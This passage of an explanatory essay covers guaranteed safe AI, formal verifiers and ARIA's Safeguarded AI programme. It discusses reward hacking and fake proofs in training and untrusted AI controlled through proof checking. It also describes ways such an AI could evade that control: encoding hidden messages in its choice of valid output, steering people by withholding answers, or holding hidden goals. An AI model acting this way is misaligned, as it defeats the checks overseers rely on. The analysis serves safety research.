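Some researchers want to extend verification to AI in the physical world anyway. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that only mathematical proof can give real assurance against powerful adversaries, since tests cover only the attacks someone tries. They proposed letting untrusted AI systems design software and machines, but accepting a design only if it came with a proof that a small, trusted program could check.

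*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, divides the task into three parts:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
2. a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
3. a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model.

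For a system that controls a power grid, the world model might contain the equations for electric current, the possible range of demand and the equipment's failure rates. The specification might be that the chance of a blackout in any hour is at most ε.

How much such a guarantee is worth depends heavily on the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters is δ, then the chance of a blackout is at most

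ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is still about one in a hundred. Reducing ε further would barely lower the total, and no proof can reduce δ.

### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has been putting these ideas into practice since 2024. It originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann says the aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

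In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI models. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple, says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme has £59 million in total, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones.

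Cybersecurity needs a much simpler world model than a power grid does. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, limits its claims to code, the hardware it runs on and the messages that reach it. It excludes attacks that trick people, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks, such as those through power consumption. It gives an estimate of 30–40% for the share of the cost of cyberattacks that comes from attacks relying on none of these, so most of the damage would continue even if every proof were perfect.

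ARIA doesn't expect perfect proofs. It explains in the call that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of threats may omit real attacks. Each team works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one week for an independent team to attack it and one week to review the results.

ARIA attributes the change of course to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so it is not an admission that modelling the physical world has failed. But the programme, which ends in 2027, will now do less to test the more ambitious claim that AI can control physical systems under a mathematical guarantee.

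### What critics and supporters dispute

Guaranteed safe AI seems to require proofs about AI systems, and Hatfield-Dodds objects that their weights are intractable to verify. Supporters reply that only the AI's output has to be verified, not the AI itself. AlphaProof works this way, and the reply is a good one when the output is a program or a fixed design. It is weaker for an AI assistant that acts freely in the world, because each action would need its own proof about the consequences.

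If the product is a neural network, such as a controller for a machine, Ammann proposes training it together with a certificate. A classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks at every step until the system reaches the desired state. For example, if a system halves its error x at each step, x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. An AI system can search for such a function, and a checker then only has to confirm that it always shrinks. Checking usually takes far less computation than searching, but the proof still applies to the controller in a model of the machine.

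Hatfield-Dodds says that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* only moves the problem by relying on a world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather use the time to ask directly what could go wrong. Supporters answer that engineers have always depended on models, and that bridges stand for centuries because engineers know which equations to use and when they apply. They add that a formal proof would let anyone check that a design follows the rules without trusting the designer. Ammann would also add monitors that compare the model with what is happening and raise an alarm when the two differ.

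This answer works for ordinary engineering, but critics point out that people who use bridge design rules want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that obeyed every rule, and a powerful search could do so more easily. AlphaEvolve's search exploited its numerical evaluators in much the same way. I think this is the critics' best argument, because guaranteed safe AI is supposed to protect people from that kind of optimizer.

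The dispute over specifications centres on DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesize DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what all human DNA does. A machine could easily prove that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences, but that is a much weaker claim than that the sequence is safe. Supporters say they would start with more mundane things, such as software, hardware and tamper-proof maintenance records. That is sensible, but it leaves the hard cases unsolved.

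Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified tools could replace generally capable AI. He argues that machine learning will outperform hand-written software at what machine learning does best, and that a tool that recommends actions becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a loop to carry them out. ARIA's current plans don't depend on such a replacement. One of Ammann's open questions is how far the work relies on AI systems being well aligned, and Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one of several approaches, and the two sides now largely agree about software.

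### Six tasks

The table sorts six tasks by the obstacle that matters most for each.

| Task | Main obstacle | What a sound verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Write code that sorts a list | None | The sorting itself, from a short specification |
| Speed up any program at all without changing its results | Undecidability | Rewrites for which someone finds a proof |
| Stop other programs from corrupting an operating system | Cost, which is falling fast | The whole condition, in a model of the hardware |
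| Make a very large image classifier ignore tiny changes to a picture | Cost, which is still too high | The same condition for smaller networks |
| Keep a power grid stable | No formal statement about the real grid, only about a model | Stability in the model |
| "Run this company well" | No formal statement | Particular rules, such as limits on payments |

Most tasks face more than one obstacle. Verifying the operating system also requires an accurate model of its hardware, and someone has to decide what counts as a tiny change to a picture.

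A verifier could make sure that the company never sends a payment above £10,000 without two approvals, or that its accounts always balance. Even hundreds of rules like these would not help the owners decide whether to close a factory that loses money but employs half a town.

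## What these systems show about powerful optimizers in general

Superoptimizers and Lean provers work on tasks for which people have managed to build a sound, or nearly sound, verifier. It is tempting to treat their record as good news about powerful optimizers of every kind. The argument from success goes roughly like this:

1. Superoptimizers, AlphaDev and AI theorem provers optimize very strongly.
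2. None of them has caused a disaster by satisfying the letter of its specification and missing the point.
3. If strong optimization by itself made such disasters likely, these systems would probably have caused one by now.
4. So strong optimization does not by itself turn a conceivable failure into an expected one.

This conclusion is compatible with some strong optimizers being dangerous. But it would still be a reason not to infer directly from a loophole in a goal that a powerful system will ruin everything through it.

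Grace similarly argues that a system can be very good at producing some result without seizing every opportunity to produce it. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed if-then rules. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy. Grace adds that drastic plans help only with long-term goals. For example, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess.

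STOKE is more like the chess player than the tidying robot. It looks for strange new methods and sometimes finds them, but its cost function covers only a program's output and speed, so nothing that happens later can improve the score.

Critics reply that hard goals are different, because a system that reliably achieves what all of humanity has failed to achieve must find new and strange routes, and most of those include steps such as gathering resources or manipulating people. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this reply. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, and Claude's proof takes 17 million lines, but no step in the proof manipulates anyone, because the kernel accepts only definitions and inferences. The danger therefore depends on which steps the system can take as well as on how hard the goal is.

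### What the search can do

AlphaDev's search was strong enough to find sorting routines from scratch where a far larger random search had failed, but all AlphaDev could do with that strength was submit a program.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to illustrate the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Grace quotes this in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, her notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She adds that picking an improbably good output from a huge space "seems not enough to make something dangerous".

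Grace also points out that it matters what the search scores. Suppose people ask a tool how to make paperclips. If it scores each plan by how many paperclips the plan would produce if followed, an off-putting plan can beat a persuasive one. But if it scores each message by how many paperclips would result from sending it, persuasion and deception can raise the score. Lean's kernel checks a proof without regard to how anyone will react to it. A language-model judge is less safe in this respect, because its score might depend on how persuasive an answer is.

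So these systems optimize strongly but have had little opportunity to cause a catastrophe, which weakens step 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any optimizer able to cause a catastrophe has a 90% chance of doing so, but that there is only one chance in 1,000 that superoptimizers are able to. The chance of seeing no catastrophe from them is then 1 − 0.001 × 0.9, or 99.91%. If all optimizers were harmless, it would be 100%. Because the absence of a catastrophe is almost equally likely in both cases, it is very weak evidence for either view over the other.

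The newer provers complicate this, because they can do much more than write proofs. A commenter on Grace's notes observes that anyone can pause a constraint solver and predict its next steps, and suspects that only opaque searches, such as those using neural networks, could produce an internal agent. STOKE is transparent in this way, whereas Claude and Gemini are opaque and can also write emails and run commands. When they work as provers, the software around them limits what they can submit, but the models keep their other abilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could take a wider range of actions than models working as provers.

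People disagree about whether mathematical skill could stay separate from such abilities as it grows. Some pessimists compare it to driving, where training a system to drive red cars well would also make it good at driving blue ones. They grant that a superhuman prover with no goals in the outside world may be possible, and that proving theorems is safer than most tasks. AlphaProof is some evidence that a specialized prover can get quite far. But developers have since found it easier to get proofs from general models, so the strongest provers now have many other skills.

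### Failures that nobody released

Step 2 is true as far as anyone knows, if "disaster" means serious harm. But the searches often produced outputs that didn't solve the intended problem. STOKE's search tended toward a program that always returned zero, and AlphaProof Nexus produced sketches that put the whole problem into one unproved lemma. These outputs did little harm because a stricter check rejected them before they reached the user. When the checks were weaker, people often had to find the fault themselves and repair the evaluator, as they did with AlphaEvolve. Most of these failures don't appear in the final results.

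The good results are much better evidence that sound verifiers reject loopholes than that strong optimization is benign. If the results were good because the search rarely found loopholes, weakening the verifier would make little difference. In practice, weaker checks have let through empty lists, impossible graphs and fake proofs.

### When the objective is nearly flawless

Optimists have a good argument even if all of this is true. A disaster of this kind requires both a strong optimizer and a flawed objective, and people can make some objectives nearly flawless.

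Let U(x) be the true value of an output x, and S(x) the score it receives. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, for any x at all. If the search picks the output x* with the highest score, and b is the output that is truly best, then

U(x*) ≥ S(x*) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

If the score is within ε of the true value for every possible output, the chosen output is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however strong the search is. A score that is badly wrong about one output in a trillion gives no such guarantee, because a strong search may find that output.

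The same issue divides Grace from her critics on learned objectives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human values are fragile. If someone left out boredom, for example, the best future by the remaining values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. Critics answer that those generators produce typical faces, while an optimizer looks for the highest score. The image that a face detector scores highest is not a face, because the detector is accurate for ordinary images but not for every image. The critics seem right about this, though it doesn't show that every learned objective would fail as badly.

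A good formal specification does better. The full specification for sorting distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones across all possible programs, though it doesn't cover speed or secrecy.

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, Eric Drexler argued that strong optimization can make an AI system safer by stripping away whatever its task doesn't need. A race car optimized for speed, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. His claim applies when the goal is limited in space, time and scope, and when the score penalizes resource use and side effects.

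Superoptimizers show why the penalty for side effects matters. STOKE's score doesn't penalize leaving a secret key in memory, so a stronger search is more likely to remove the instruction that wipes it. Drexler also argued that optimization would exclude abilities that a task doesn't need, because they use resources. This was true of AlphaDev but not of the general models that now write proofs. Developers evidently find it worthwhile to train one large model for many tasks.

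Miranda is more optimistic about objectives and suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. People would then mainly have to ask the right question. Even if that is true, the inequality above helps only once somebody has written the specification. Miranda accepts that people may have to work out for themselves what they want.

### Only tasks with a verifier

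People chose these tasks largely because they could check the answers. That is why the objectives look so good, and why these results can't show what a strong optimizer would do with a task without a sound verifier.

People could keep making this choice and use strong optimizers only where a sound verifier exists. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* considers how much people could achieve this way with an AI they don't trust at all. The AI would answer only formal questions, and each answer would need a proof. It could design software and hardware to a specification, and perhaps molecular machines if somebody could specify them. The main obstacle is that people have no mathematical definition of many of the problems they most want to solve.

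Some pessimists accept that a sealed prover might be safe if its checker released only one bit, "proved" or "not proved". But they think it would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe, because researchers working on that problem rarely know which theorem they need. That seems fair, but preventing catastrophe is a narrow test of usefulness. The xv6 proof shows that verified software is already practical at a small scale. A harder problem for the optimist's policy is that everyone with a strong optimizer would have to follow it, including people with profitable tasks that no verifier covers.

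### Filtering outputs and training the searcher

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can validate a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. This is the main advantage of filtering an AI's output with a verifier, but even when the verifier is sound, the AI still has some choice over which valid output to produce.

When several outputs are valid, the searcher can choose which one to submit. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three numbers, so a choice among them could encode about 12 bits of information. A proof of 17 million lines leaves room for far more. STOKE has no aims of its own, but an AI that did might use this freedom to send a message or to favour a program with a harmful property that the specification doesn't cover.

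*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes a way to remove that choice. People could ask for the shortest valid answer and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order, so that only one answer is acceptable. They could find it by asking first whether an answer shorter than some length exists, then whether one begins with a given symbol, and so on.

A valid answer proves each "yes", but a "no" is harder to check, so the proposal checks it with an interactive proof. A verifier with little computing power asks a powerful prover partly random questions, and a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing. In principle, this works for any problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation took an extremely long time.

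The AI could still refuse to answer, or choose when to answer. A fixed waiting time removes the choice of timing, but refusal is harder to deal with because people can't always tell it from honest failure. The AI might steer people towards the questions it wanted them to ask by withholding some answers. The proposal treats this as a potentially fatal problem.

Filtering also leaves the searcher unchanged, unlike training. STOKE's cost function may give a good score to a useless program, but STOKE starts each task afresh, so this doesn't affect later searches. A neural network trained on the same cost function could learn to produce useless programs of that kind.

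Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model tries a trick on one problem in 1,000 and works honestly on the rest. The trick always passes the checker, and honest work passes half the time. This checker is tolerable as a filter, because only about 0.2% of the answers it accepts are fake. Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the weight of each approach by its pass rate. The odds of the model using the trick start at 1 to 999 and double every round. After 10 rounds, the model uses the trick about half the time, and after 20 rounds it does so 99.9% of the time.

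Real training is messier, but fake proofs took over LongCat's training in a similarly abrupt way. If the checker had been sound, the trick would never have earned a reward, and training would have discouraged it. A small flaw in a checker can therefore matter much more in training than in a final check. It would be worse if the model went on to look for flaws in other checkers, as one side of the $256 bet on Lean fears. The fake proofs don't show how often that happens.

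Even a sound checker doesn't control everything a model learns. Another commenter on Grace's notes points out that a search can find an agent whose goals differ from the search's objective. A model could earn every reward with valid proofs and still have other aims, which the kernel would not detect. That may be tolerable while the model's output goes only to the kernel, but it is much more worrying if someone later gives the model other ways to act, such as an email account.

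### Verifier's law

In 2025 Wei proposed what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is highly verifiable if it has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
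- The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

One example of a verifiable task is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Lean gives only a yes-or-no verdict, but Wei notes that averaging many such verdicts gives a graded score. He thinks verifiability matters because a network learns most when it gets frequent, informative feedback.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. The mathematical results of 2026 are better support, because they came after Wei's prediction. "Proportional" is still too strong, because AlphaProof did far better at number theory than at combinatorics, although the same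 kernel checked both.

If the law is roughly right, AI will have what Wei calls a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy to verify. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The law predicts the fastest progress in Lean mathematics, so the proof is weaker evidence about an AI's ability to run a company or win a war. But a general model found the proof, so those abilities may not be far off.

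The law also applies to checks that are not sound. Wei says any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works properly. But a layperson can't see whether it stores passwords safely. A model trained on laypeople's judgments would learn to make websites that seem to work, and security would improve only if better security happened to make the websites seem to work better. For tasks without a good verifier, the law therefore predicts slower progress on what people want and perhaps rapid progress on whatever substitute they measure.

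People can make some tasks easier to verify. Wei suggests preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. Kim points out in *Rethinking verifiability* that people may be able to verify parts of a problem even when they can't verify the whole. For example, a research agent could check its calculations and citations as it works. Those checks would catch many errors but would not show whether the research question was worth asking.

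The amount of work that needs checking keeps growing. Monperrus, a software researcher, describes AI systems that write a full paper in minutes, while each submission takes hours to review. At five minutes per paper and five hours per review, one such system would keep 60 reviewers busy. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he proposes automating the checking too. Lean can check a paper's proofs automatically. Another language model would probably assess the paper's importance, and authors could train their own models to score well with it.
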